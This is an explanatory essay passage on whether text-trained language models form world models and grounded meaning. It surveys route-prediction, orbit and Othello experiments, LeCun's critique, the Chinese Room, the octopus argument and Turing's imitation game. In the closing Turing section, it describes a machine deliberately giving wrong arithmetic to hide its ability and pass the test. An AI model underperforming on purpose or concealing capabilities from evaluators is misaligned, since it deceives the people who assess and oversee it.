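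The choice of routes seems to matter more than the training task. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) used the shortest routes and trained networks to predict up to eight tokens ahead. They also tied these predictions to the internal states the network reaches later on the real route. This raised the same-state score from 11 to 14 percent, and the share of valid routes with 1 percent detours from 69 to 73 percent. In the original study, switching from shortest to random routes raised the same-state score from 10 to 50 percent. The random set was also about 40 times larger, but size can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained on the simulated-traffic set scored only 5 percent, even though that set was 14 times larger than the shortest-route set.

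The benefits for ordinary text are less clear. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. The models averaged 59.2 percent on a group of language tests with the additional task and 58.8 percent without it, but the task also increased the code length of new web text by about 0.05 bits per token. The same task that gave a better street map thus made text compression slightly worse, perhaps because the two tasks compete for the same weights. This is some evidence against the view that a shorter code automatically brings coherence.

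### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Newton could also calculate the force acting on it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the forces that act on the planets.

Their method relies on inductive bias, a learner's preference for some general rules over others. Every learner needs such a preference because a few examples never determine a single rule. If a network organises its input by the true state of the world, a little further training on a new property of that state should teach it to predict that property correctly in other cases.

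The study applied this to a corridor of five cells, where standing still was also a move. The researchers randomly labelled each cell 0 or 1, trained each network on 100 walks paired with the labels of the cells where they ended, and checked the labels it gave to other walks. They repeated this with 100 different sets of examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for giving walks to the same cell the same label and 0.68 for distinguishing walks to different cells. A recurrent network scored 0.78 and 0.92. Before this training, all the networks had predicted only legal moves.

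The transformer also confused middle cells with each other more than with the end cells, as expected if it mostly kept the information needed for the next move.

For the orbits, the team simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and wrote the positions as sequences of coordinates. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planets don't move.

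The researchers then trained this network further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. They gave the network 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its predictions. The program found a different false law for each of five samples of systems. In the best formula for one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and in the best formula for another, to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same program found Newton's law every time when applied to a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

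A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the training sequences contained almost no information about it. The researchers reduced this problem by revealing two true forces for every system in the test, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the paths, and it too produced a false law.

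A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so a model with a law in its training text will not necessarily apply it where it fits. The test covered only five solar systems, though, and later models may do much better.

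### What this means for the compression argument

The orbit network is a counterexample to the strong claim that excellent prediction requires understanding what causes the data. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that compression favours a partial world model. A network can continue an ellipse if it represents the ellipse's shape and the speed along it. Forces never appeared in the sequences, so representing them would have saved no bits.

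These networks trained on a single kind of sequence, so the experiments don't show what happens when many subjects share the same weights. Ordinary text describes planets, falling glasses, bridges and exam questions, and one notion of force would help with all of them. The networks were also small, but making them larger may not solve the problem, because a larger network also has more room for separate rules that each work in one situation.

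The networks had also learned something useful. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves was then trained to identify which player has more discs on the board. It was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a transformer trained on the disc task from scratch. A network without any information about the board would not have had this advantage.

Human models of the world are patchy too. In 1978, Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California, because Nevada is east of California. Reno is further west. A map drawn from such answers would also contain impossible directions. In 1980, Michael McCloskey and colleagues found that many students expected a ball to keep curving after it left a curved tube, although people who believe this can still catch a ball.

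This reply answers the objection that the networks have no world model simply because it contains errors, but it doesn't account for the severe failures on detours. A driver with a distorted idea of Manhattan can usually still find the way when a street is closed, but two of the three taxi networks could not.

### Fractured representations

Two networks can produce identical output from very different internal structures. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues compared networks that each draw a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked and the software made small random changes to the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues trained the others in the usual way, by adjusting weights to reduce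 error, until they drew the same pictures.

In the Picbreeder network for one of the pictures, a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth while the rest stayed intact. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that matched no part of a skull. The paper calls the conventional network's representation fractured, because it handles what should be one fact, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent change together.

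If language models are like this inside, they could answer familiar questions correctly but fail when a small change affects only some of the pieces. The taxi networks fit that description. But the experiment is weak evidence about language models, and Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large networks as a hypothesis. Their network was trained to draw only one skull, so its training did not reward separating the mouth from the rest. Separating them would help a language model more, because it has to predict millions of sentences about mouths.

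### Collections of heuristics

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, goes further in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), arguing that text prediction gives language models large collections of heuristics for predicting tokens instead of a model of the world. Training retains only what helps predict the next token, so if something easier to learn than a world model is enough for that, the network will probably learn it instead. He doesn't think Othello-GPT refutes this, because the full state of an Othello board can be worked out from the moves, and he sees no reason to think the state of the physical world can be worked out from a description in words.

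Spiegel's example is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple." The grammar is fine, but people notice the mistake because they know how big fridges and apples are. A system without that knowledge could still reject the sentence if it had special grammatical categories for fridges and apples and a rule that apples can be in fridges but not the reverse. It would need such rules for every sensible combination, and Spiegel thinks a network could learn them from enough text. The network would then have a very elaborate grammar but no grasp of what the words mean.

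The number of rules is a problem for this account. With 10,000 nouns, there are about 100 million sentences of the form "the X is in the Y", so storing one bit for each would take about 100 million bits. Storing a rough size for each noun would take perhaps 10 bits per noun, or 100,000 bits, and would give the right answer in most cases, including for pairs that never occur in the training text. Size isn't enough, since a brick is larger than an apple but can't hold one, but a few more properties would cover most of the exceptions. The limited space in the weights therefore favours storing properties of the objects over listing the combinations.

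Spiegel could answer that this is still grammar, with size as one more category. But then the two sides would be describing the same internal structure under different names, and would disagree only about grounding. His argument is stronger for skills that people rarely put into words, such as his example of sweeping a floor. A robot could not learn how hard to press the broom by sorting nouns into categories, however many it used.

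### LeCun's case that text is too narrow

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the best-known version of this argument. He left Meta to found AMI Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars to build world models from video and other sensory data, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from late November, gives Yann LeCun's current figures for how much data text and vision provide. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes. That is as much data as the largest models get from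 text that would take a person thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun had earlier estimated that the child receives 50 times as much data as the text contains. He put the text at 20 terabytes and the child's data at about 1,000 terabytes, based on an optic nerve carrying 20 megabytes per second. In his current figures, the two amounts are almost equal.

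Counting bytes is a poor way to compare visual input with text. Most of what the eye receives is nearly the same as a moment before, so a good compressor would shrink it enormously, whereas a sentence such as "the glass fell off the table" already leaves out everything except the event. LeCun could reply that the repetition is useful because a learner discovers how objects move by predicting each moment from the last. That may well be right, but then his argument depends on what kind of information text leaves out, and the number of bytes adds little to it.

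People blind from birth are another difficulty for the argument from bandwidth. In 2019, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny found that blind and sighted adults largely agreed about the shape, size and texture of animals, but disagreed more about their colour. Colour is the easiest of these to put into words, so the blind participants had probably not just memorised descriptions. They seem to have inferred how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. A person can therefore learn a great deal about the visible world without the 115 terabytes. But blind people also move around and handle objects, so this doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

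LeCun also argues from what current systems can do. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports a speech he gave in Seoul in October, in which he accepted that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. At Brown University in April, he called current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

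Part of the disagreement is about definitions. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun uses "world model" to mean a system that predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action, so that it can plan. Othello-GPT's representation of the board would not be enough by itself to meet this definition, although it meets a looser one that requires only a representation of the current state. Someone can agree with LeCun that a language model learns too little from text to control a robot and still think it learns a partial model of the world, such as who is holding the glass.

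### Descriptions of the same scene

LeCun's own research suggests that text contains more about the visible world than ordinary training gets out of it. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, start from the observation that language models and image models organise things more similarly as they grow. They measured this with 1,024 pairs of images and texts. For each pair, they compared the ten nearest items in a text model with the ten nearest in DINOv2, a network trained only on images. Qwen2.5, a language model with 72 billion weights, shared 15.4 percent of these neighbours with DINOv2, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance.

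They then trained a text network with only 109 million weights to give similar representations to two separate descriptions of the same scene, rather than to predict how a text continues. This network shared 18.4 percent of its neighbours with DINOv2, more than any language model they tested. A network trained for next-token prediction on the same texts shared only 11.1 percent.

Their explanation is that the beginning and end of a document share the author's vocabulary and style as well as the subject, so a next-token predictor uses part of its capacity to model the style. Two independent descriptions of a scene share only the scene. This fits the code-length view, in which predictable wording saves bits just as facts do.

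The result weakens the claim that text carries too little information, at least about what scenes contain, and supports a different claim, that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn it. The comparison depends on knowing which descriptions belong to the same scene, which a collection of documents doesn't specify, so it isn't quite a comparison of text with text. Even for the best network, more than four fifths of the neighbours differed from DINOv2's.

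### Unfamiliar games

Most of these failures come from small networks or older models. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well current systems can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world, using small interactive games without instructions. A player has to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying things. The task is close to building a world model as LeCun defines it, except that the games are abstract puzzles rather than physical surroundings.

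The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every game when the test appeared in March, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's results in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent. Some systems built on language models can therefore now learn how an unfamiliar environment responds to their actions, even if LeCun is right about robots.

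We can't tell from the scores how much of this ability comes from compressing text, since images and later stages of training also shaped both models. While playing, the models can write out long chains of reasoning, test a guess and correct it, which the taxi networks could not do. The software around the model matters too, since GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The rise from under 1 percent took eight months, while the amount of human writing in the world hardly changed, so other parts of the training probably account for much of the rise.

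## Versions of the claim that models only handle symbols

Some critics hold that even a network with a perfect map of Manhattan would understand nothing about Manhattan, because it has only ever handled symbols. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

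Part of the disagreement arises because people use the phrase "only symbols" for three different claims. The arbitrary-marks claim is that a language model follows rules for moving marks around, and that what the marks stand for makes no difference. The word-relations claim is that the model has learned only which words go together, such as "glass" with "shatter". The no-contact claim is that however much internal structure the model has, none of it is about glasses, because the model has never had any contact with one.

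### Symbols and vectors

A mark is arbitrary if any other mark would do as well. A programmer can rename the queen "X7" throughout a hand-written chess program, and the program will play exactly as before. The numbers that identify tokens are arbitrary in the same way. "Glass" might be token 90 or token 4,312, and a developer who shuffled the numbers before training would get an equally good model.

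But the network immediately replaces the token's number with a vector, a list of numbers that its layers then recompute. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that training shapes these vectors, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. A random new vector for "glass" would work less well than the old one, because the network treats similar vectors similarly and would no longer treat "glass" much like "cup". The claim that models handle only arbitrary marks is therefore false of the vectors, though it is true of the arithmetic done on them, since a processor multiplies two numbers the same way whatever they represent.

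The word-relations claim correctly describes the data a text-only model is trained on, but it may be wrong about what the network learns from it. Othello-GPT's activations represent whose discs are on the four central squares, even though its vocabulary has no tokens for those squares.

The claim that models have no contact with the world fits a text-only network well if contact has to be direct. It fits less well if indirect contact counts, because people who had dropped glasses wrote some of the training text, so real glasses indirectly affected the network's weights.

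### Searle's Chinese Room

The most famous argument that handling symbols is not understanding is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980). Searle imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first, and then a third, with rules for sending certain characters back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions about it, and the rules a program. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

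He had in mind a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a customer who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. Applied to language models, the argument runs:

1. A program consists of rules that operate on symbols by their form alone.
2. A person can follow any such rules without understanding the symbols.
3. So running the right program is not enough for understanding.
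4. A language model only runs a program.
5. So a language model does not understand.

Searle's Chinese room argument does not rule out machines that understand. Searle considered the brain a machine that understands because of its biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his target was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whether neurons or transistors play that role.

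The best-known objection, called the systems reply, accepts the second premise but denies that the third step follows from it. The man in the room acts as a computer's processor, and nobody expects a processor to understand the programs it runs. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules, paper and writing. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and do the work in his head. He argues that he would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

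Suppose someone now asks him in English whether the customer ate the hamburger. He has no idea, but if they ask in Chinese, he produces the right answer. Searle concludes that nothing in him understands Chinese. A defender of the systems reply can say instead that the man's head contains two systems that don't share information. The thought experiment doesn't settle which description is right.

The argument also leaves open what the rules do, which matters more for world models. Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights, so a person could run it by hand, though each move would take nine or ten months at one multiplication per second without sleep. The person would write down legal moves without knowing that they belonged to a game. But a researcher could read the board from the numbers the person had written down, and changing some of those numbers would change the moves. The person's ignorance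 is therefore no evidence about whether the calculation represents a board. At most, the argument shows that representing the board is not the same as understanding Othello.

According to the robot reply, running a program in a box isn't enough for understanding, but a computer inside a robot with a camera and arms could understand. Searle answers that the camera only sends more symbols into the room. The man in the room would receive strings of digits and send others back, without knowing that the digits he received came from a camera or that the ones he sent moved an arm. If Searle is right, training on photographs and video wouldn't give a language model understanding either, so the Chinese Room isn't a reason to doubt models trained only on text more than models trained on images too.

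Searle's argument may also rule out understanding in brains. The eyes send the brain nerve impulses, which don't carry labels identifying their source. Searle therefore needs something in the brain's biology to explain why a brain can understand and a program can't. He thought it existed, but he left it to biologists to identify.

### Can syntax be enough?

Searle's slogan was that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Syntax means the rules for handling symbols by their form, and semantics means what the symbols are about. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) refers back to syntactic semantics, a view he has defended since the 1980s, which holds that enough syntax of the right kind is sufficient for semantics.

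When a woman sees a glass or hears the word "glass", her brain works with the nerve activity this causes. So although meaning seems to connect a word inside the head with a thing outside it, her brain has to make the connection by relating one internal item to another. Rapaport uses "syntax" broadly, for all relations among the items within one system, so this connection counts as syntax. If people understand words this way, a computer could too, provided it has internal stand-ins for outside things as well as for words.

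Rapaport does not think language models have reached this point. His January 2026 essay lists 18 abilities that an intelligent system might need, including a model of the world. He accepts that language models can answer a wide variety of questions, but not that they use such a model to do so. He grants that they may form world models on their own during training, but finds it unclear whether they use those models.

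Interventions can test whether a model uses what it represents, and in some cases it does. Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used the fact that Dallas is in Texas. By Rapaport's criteria, these results support a limited kind of understanding. They don't show that the models meet his other requirements, which include making plans, caring about truth and learning from experience.

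### Harnad's dictionary

The eyes connect Rapaport's stand-ins for a glass to actual glasses. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could be connected to things in a system that has only symbols, and called this the symbol grounding problem. Suppose you know no Chinese and have to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. You look up a word and find a string of other characters, and looking those up leads only to more characters, however long you continue.

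The argument's premises are that a definition helps only someone who already knows what some of its words refer to, and that a computer program starts without knowing what any word refers to. If both are true, the program's symbols mean something only to the people who read its output.

Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. A system would store how things look (iconic representations) and which features distinguish one kind of thing from another (categorical representations). Once the system has grounded "horse" and "stripes" this way, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

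Few words need such a connection. In *Minimal Grounding Sets, Universal Grammar, and ChatGPT*, a published exchange with the chatbot, Harnad discusses the smallest set of words from which a dictionary can define all the others. To find it, researchers draw the dictionary as a network, with arrows from each defining word to the words it helps define, and look for the smallest set of words whose removal breaks every circle of definitions. In 2016, Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues found that this set makes up about 1 percent of a dictionary, so a learner would need to ground about 1,000 words directly for a dictionary of 100,000.

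The best reply is that a dictionary contains far less information than the text a language model trains on. A dictionary gives each word a short definition, whereas trillions of tokens show how often each word occurs near every other. These patterns can be enough to match words between languages. In 2017, Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook trained word vectors separately for pairs of languages, then rotated one set of vectors until its overall shape fitted the other. Words that ended up close together were often translations of each other, although the team had used no dictionary or translated texts.

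Harnad had anticipated part of this reply. He pointed out that people can decipher ancient scripts only because they already know another language and the world it describes. Conneau's method also connects symbols to other symbols. It shows that the relations among words are distinctive enough to identify most of those words, provided there is something to compare them with. This weakens the claim that a symbols-only system learns next to nothing, but it doesn't supply the connection to the world that Harnad was asking for.

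### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned the grounding problem into an argument about language models in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, highly intelligent but ignorant of English and of life on land, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. The argument behind the story has four steps:

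1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A model trained only on text receives only the expressions.
3. A learner cannot learn a relation from one side of it.
4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when a castaway with a few sticks, chased by an angry bear, asked for help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. They gave this request to GPT-2, whose replies were no help. Today's chatbots handle such requests easily, so the story no longer works as a prediction about what models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell it with an octopus so good that the castaways never notice. Their version keeps only the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing, whatever they achieve.

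The third step is the weakest. The corridor walker's reports never mention the walker's position, but a predictor can work it out because the position affects the reports. Coelho Mollo and Millière give examples of how the world shapes even the form of ordinary language. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened, and "here and there" puts the nearer place first. One side of a relation can contain a lot of information about the other if the other helped produce it. The only differences that can't be learned from the text are those that leave no trace in it, like the one between the corridor and the lift.

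Bender and Koller also accept that a model might learn some meaning if the text comes with "grounding data". By this standard, the programs in Jin and Rinard's experiment were not pure form, because each came with grids that showed what it did. But ordinary web text also contains sums with their results, programs with their output and chess games with their final positions. If these count as grounding data, the second step is false of real training text. If they don't count because they are just characters, it is hard to say why the grids should.

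A newer argument, based on intentions, avoids these problems. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. They reject the reply that the words already have a meaning in English, which the model takes over from the community whose text it learned from. Their argument concerns the model's outputs rather than its internal states, so on their view a network could track the glass perfectly and its sentences about the glass would still be meaningless.

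### Meaning as conceptual role

The first step of the octopus argument fails if meaning doesn't depend on reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that it doesn't in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet but differ in meaning. "Unicorn" refers to nothing but still means something. And nobody learns what a prime number is by physically encountering one.

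They hold that meaning depends on conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. Someone has the concept of a glass if they expect it to hold water, to break when it falls on stone and to resemble a cup more than a plate. If so, we can't determine whether a language model has meanings from its design, training text or training task. We have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. Answering the question would then take experiments, although the Chinese Room and octopus thought experiments were supposed to answer it by reasoning alone.

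Shani and colleagues found that models group nouns into roughly the same categories as people do but barely reproduce people's judgements of which birds are typical. A defender of conceptual role would conclude that the models share part of our concept of a bird, which seems more sensible than saying that they simply have the concept or lack it.

The main difficulty is that many different worlds can fit the same set of relations. The five-state counter that predicts the walker's reports has the same role whether the reports come from a corridor or a lift. Coelho Mollo and Millière object more generally that indefinitely many sets of concepts fit together perfectly well, so something besides their fit has to make one of them a description of our world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the related point that even theories that define meaning by the inferences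 a word allows need some words, such as "cat" in "this is a cat", to connect with perception and action.

Piantadosi and Hill could reply that people don't have much more than conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts, for quarks or distant galaxies. That's true, but people's ideas about quarks connect to instruments, photographs and tables that they have seen. So conceptual role is probably a large part of meaning, but not all of it.

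### Reference through other people's words

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the positions in this debate by whether they grant models inferential or referential meaning and, for reference, by whether they trace it to internal or external causes. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend reference, and first separate five things that people call grounding. Applied to the word "glass", these are:

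| Kind of grounding | What it connects "glass" to |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | Actual glasses |
| Sensorimotor | How a glass looks and feels, and how to hold one |
| Relational | Other words, such as "cup" and "fragile" |
| Communicative | What the other speaker in a conversation means by it |
| Epistemic | Entries about glasses in a store of facts |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect a representation to further representations. Harnad's own solution has the same problem, since a stored image of a glass also needs something that makes it an image *of* a glass.

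They imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and does over a lifetime, and a network trained to continue such recordings from millions of people. This network would associate the word "glass" with sights, sounds and hand movements. But like a language model, it would only be continuing recorded sequences, and it would never have touched a glass. They conclude that a body and senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

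One proposal, which follows mainstream theories of representation, sets two conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and training, learning or evolution must have selected the state because it carries that information. The second condition makes error possible. A state selected to indicate that a glass is unsupported misrepresents the glass if it is active when the glass is on a table. Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't misrepresent fire because it wasn't selected to carry that information.

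They argue that testimony can meet the first condition. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others, who had themselves learned of it from others. On this view, a language model can also refer to uranium because it learned of it from what people wrote.

The second condition is harder to meet, because next-token prediction rewards a model for being right about the text rather than the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is fine-tuning. When raters reward accurate answers, the model's success depends on facts about the world, and training keeps the internal states that help it get those facts right. In a Brains Blog post about the paper's final 2026 version, they still present this as their most straightforward argument. They argue "more tentatively" that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough,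 mainly in formal domains such as board games.

Their strongest argument gives little support to the claim that *compressing text* produces representations of the world, since it relies on fine-tuning, which comes after the compression. The argument also has a gap, because raters reward what they believe. If they share a popular myth, training selects states that track the myth. Tasks with checkable answers don't have this problem, since a program that crashes fails whatever anyone believes about it. But children also learn from adults who are sometimes wrong, and few people would say that this prevents the children's words from referring to anything.

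Their case for prediction alone may be stronger than they suggest. Suppose training has produced a state that is active when a text describes an unsupported object. The state survives because it helps predict "fell", which it does because unsupported objects do fall and people write about it. That fact about objects is therefore part of why training kept the state. A critic can answer that the state would have survived just as well in a world without gravity whose inhabitants wrote the same sentences, but it would be hard to explain why they wrote them.

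A reader objected under the post that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that longer causal chains don't change this. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept the example, because they had already said in the post that having states with content does not entail having a mind or understanding language. If their account is right, it answers the no-contact claim as a claim about reference, but they did not mean it to show that language models understand.

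### What text conveys about colours, directions and bodies

If a network's words can gain reference through text, people's interactions with things must leave traces in how words relate to each other. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes training as turning these traces into stable numerical relations inside the model. Several experiments have measured how much of the world's structure ends up in the model.

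Colour is a good test because a text-only model has never had any visual input. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. The distances between the models' representations partly matched those in CIELAB, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. The study measured the kind of similarity in Sutskever's example of red, orange and blue.

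In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick went further and tested whether a model could connect such a structure to something outside ordinary prose. They made small grids of text characters, in which the position of one special character illustrated a word such as "left" or "northeast". The models received examples for only some of the words and had to apply the rest. Only the largest model, GPT-3, could do this. It also succeeded when the researchers rotated the grids so that, for example, "north" no longer pointed up. A model that had only memorised descriptions of ordinary maps would have failed on the rotated grids.

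The eight compass directions show why a few examples can be enough. They are evenly spaced around a circle. There are eight ways to rotate this circle onto itself and eight more that also flip it, so the relations among the directions leave 16 ways to match the words to a grid. An example of "north" leaves only two, the correct one and its mirror image, and an example of "east" then settles all the other directions. A model that has learned the circle from text therefore needs two examples instead of eight. This is Harnad's minimal grounding set on a small scale, and it suggests that text alone can provide most of the grounding but can't complete it.

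Patel and Pavlick found something similar with colours. They gave GPT-3 examples that paired colour names with their RGB codes, which are three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, and GPT-3 then produced good codes for other colour names. This result is less convincing because many web pages list colour names with these codes, and GPT-3 may have memorised some of them. A strict critic would add that the grids and codes are themselves text, so GPT-3 handled only symbols in both experiments.

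Work with images partly answers this critic. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2023 study by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who connected an image network to a language model through a single linear function, which can stretch and rotate vectors but not do anything complicated. This was often enough for the language model to describe pictures accurately. The function had to be trained on captioned pictures, so the connection to images didn't come from text alone. But such a simple function could hardly have worked unless the language model already organised words much as the image network organised images.

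Text conveys much less about some things than about others. In 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and models from OpenAI and Google rated about 4,400 words. The ratings covered features unconnected with the body, such as how pleasant a thing is, sensory features, such as how strongly people experience it through smell, and motor features, such as how much it involves the hands or feet. The models matched people best on the features unconnected with the body, less well on the sensory features and worst on the motor features. Models also trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision.

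The compression argument would lead us to expect this pattern. People often write about whether something is pleasant, but they rarely write down which muscles they use to pick up a glass, so a network saves few bits by representing those muscles. The evidence is limited because the models were chatbots that had to state their ratings in words, and a model may represent something it rates inaccurately. The result also fits Spiegel's point about the broom. A network trained on text seems to learn that a glass is fragile and resembles a cup, but it seems to learn much less about what it is like to hold a glass.

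### What a partial world model would refute

If a network uses and updates a partial world model, the word-relations claim is false for the part of the world that the model covers. Othello-GPT is a counterexample for Othello. The refutation is less complete for ordinary text. "Texas" is a word, so a critic can still describe the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin as a chain of word associations. That description would be harder to defend if a model read a paragraph that never mentioned support and still tracked whether a glass was supported, but the evidence for such updating is still weak.

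Even a complete world model wouldn't refute Searle's conclusion, because his premises don't depend on what the program represents. Someone convinced by the Chinese Room argument has no reason to change their mind when researchers find a representation of a game board inside a network. But they also can't use the argument to predict that the network will fail at anything, since the man in the room answers every question correctly.

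The corridor and the lift show why the no-contact claim survives too. The walker and the lift operator could, by chance, produce exactly the same list of reports. Two networks that started with the same weights and trained on these lists in the same way would end up identical. If causal history determines what a representation is about, the counter in one network is about a corridor and the counter in the other is about a lift. No probe or intervention could reveal this difference, because the networks are the same inside.

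People who say that a text-trained model is out of touch with the world have to argue about where its text came from and what its training rewarded. The model has a causal connection to glasses through the people who wrote about them, so critics have to show that this connection is too indirect, even though an equally indirect one is enough for people who talk about uranium. Harnad gives the best available answer, which is that those people have handled stones, metals and spoons and understand "uranium" through words they grounded themselves, while a text-only model has grounded no words this way.

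## What Turing proposed, and how language models did in the test

The man in Searle's Chinese Room gives correct answers without understanding them. Thirty years before Searle, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by its answers alone. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and if these followed ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he thought absurd. So he replaced the question with one about a game.

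### The imitation game

A man, a woman and an interrogator play the imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and exchanges typed messages with them to work out which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, for example by describing his long hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator, but truthfully saying that she is the woman does little, because the man can say the same.

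A machine then takes the man's place. Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as when the man and the woman play. Later in the paper, he has the machine play against a man. Most people who run the test today use a simpler version, in which the interrogator talks to a machine and a human and has to pick the human. The machine passes if the interrogator does no better than chance.

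Typing hides voices and looks, which Turing considered irrelevant, but the interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator requests a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying "I never could write poetry". In another, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621. In a
chess problem, the interrogator has only a king, and the witness has a king and a rook. After 15 seconds, the witness finds the move that gives checkmate.

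The answer to the sum is wrong; the correct total is 105,721. Turing does not point this out, but he writes later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it is a machine. A machine can therefore improve its chances of passing by hiding an ability. The chess problem comes closest to testing for a world model, because the right move depends on where the three pieces stand.

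Turing considered the objection that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose the game. He called this objection "very strong" but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. So in his view, a machine that fails the test may still be able to think.

### Knowing something or repeating it like a parrot

In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written the sonnet. Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. He said the same was true of other people, but instead of arguing about whether they think, we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

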